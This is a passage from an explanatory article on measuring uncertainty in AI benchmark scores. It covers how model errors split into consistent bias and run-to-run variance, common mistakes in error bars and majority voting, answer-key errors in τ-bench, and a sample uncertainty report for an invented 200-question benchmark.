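**1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).**

The first part is the consistent error, or squared bias. The second is the variance of a single answer, which also causes run-to-run noise. The researchers add up each part over all questions and calculate the inconsistent share of the total, which is 50% for the coin-flip model described earlier and zero for the all-or-nothing model.

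With pass-or-fail grades, a model that gives a different wrong answer every time counts as consistent, because its grade is always 0. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues therefore used a measure that compares the probabilities of all the options, so that switching between wrong options counts as inconsistency.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question in most tests, using models from 2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The inconsistent share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Because those questions were also harder, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but a clearly higher inconsistent share. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

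A higher share of inconsistent errors does not necessarily mean there are more of them. If a model's total error falls from 40% to 20% and the inconsistent part falls from 10% to 8%, the inconsistent share of the total rises from 25% to 40%. A report should therefore include both parts of the error.

Separating bias from variance also suggests what to fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the option probabilities from several o4-mini answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Repeated attempts can therefore help with inconsistent errors, while consistent errors need a better model, better instructions or information the model lacked. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the variance for each task, because developers can investigate a fixed set of failed tasks more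 easily than failures that change from run to run.

An answer that a model gives consistently and confidently may also be marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key. Princeton University researchers found such mistakes in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. The mistakes made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. On a checked subset without the known mistakes, almost every agent did better on measures of how well it predicted its own success.

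### Common mistakes

Some reports use average confidence as an error bar. For example, a report might give a score of 80% and add "±10%" because the model's average confidence was 90%. One sign of this mistake is an error bar that doesn't shrink as the benchmark gets larger. With 2,000 independent questions, the standard error of that score is 0.9 points. The report should give that figure and compare confidence with accuracy separately.

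A narrow interval around a high score can also make a single answer seem more reliable than it is. A score of 90% on 10,000 questions has a 95% interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%, but one answer in ten is wrong. If a task needs 20 independent answers at that accuracy, the chance that all are right is 12%. Princeton University researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

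Another common error is treating repeatable answers as correct. A report has probably made this error if it gives an agreement rate, or cites temperature zero as evidence of reliability, without giving the accuracy of the answers that agree. In the invented 200-question example, only 69% of fully agreed answers were correct. The remedy is to grade a random sample of the agreed answers, though even 100 graded answers without a mistake are consistent with an error rate of about 3%.

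Another mistake is to base a general claim about ability on an interval from repeated runs alone, as with the Terminal-Bench intervals that Wang calls "incorrect". Suppose an agent averages 50% over five runs of 80 tasks, and about a third of the variance of a single grade comes from variation between attempts at the same task. An interval from the runs alone would extend 2.8 points each way, while one that also allowed for variation between tasks would extend 9.5. A warning sign is that the interval shrinks towards zero as runs are added to the same tasks. The evaluator can correct this by averaging each task's grades, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages.

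Evaluators sometimes use *majority voting* to make a score steadier, collecting several answers to each question and grading only the most common one. Wang points out that this measures a different system. On true-or-false questions, voting can even reverse a ranking. A model that always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest stays at 70%, while a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly rises from 60% to nearly 100% with enough votes. If the long-run score changes with the number of votes, it no longer measures single answers. Averaging the grades of repeated answers reduces noise without changing the long-run score. Voting is appropriate if users will also get the majority answer.

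### A sample report

This sample report uses the invented 200-question benchmark and its two confidence groups. It gives both kinds of uncertainty in five sentences.

The model answered 200 questions five times each and averaged 62% correct. The standard error is 0.7 points for new answers to the same questions and 3.1 points for new questions of the same kind. The larger figure gives a 95% interval of 56% to 68% for accuracy on questions of this kind. The average does not show whether a particular answer is right, so each answer is also labeled high or low confidence. In one run, 83% of the 112 high-confidence answers were right (95% interval 75% to 89%), compared with 35% of the 88 low-confidence answers (26% to 46%). These results apply to one prompt and one type of question, so the confidence labels would need to be checked again before anyone relies on them for other prompts or types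 of question.
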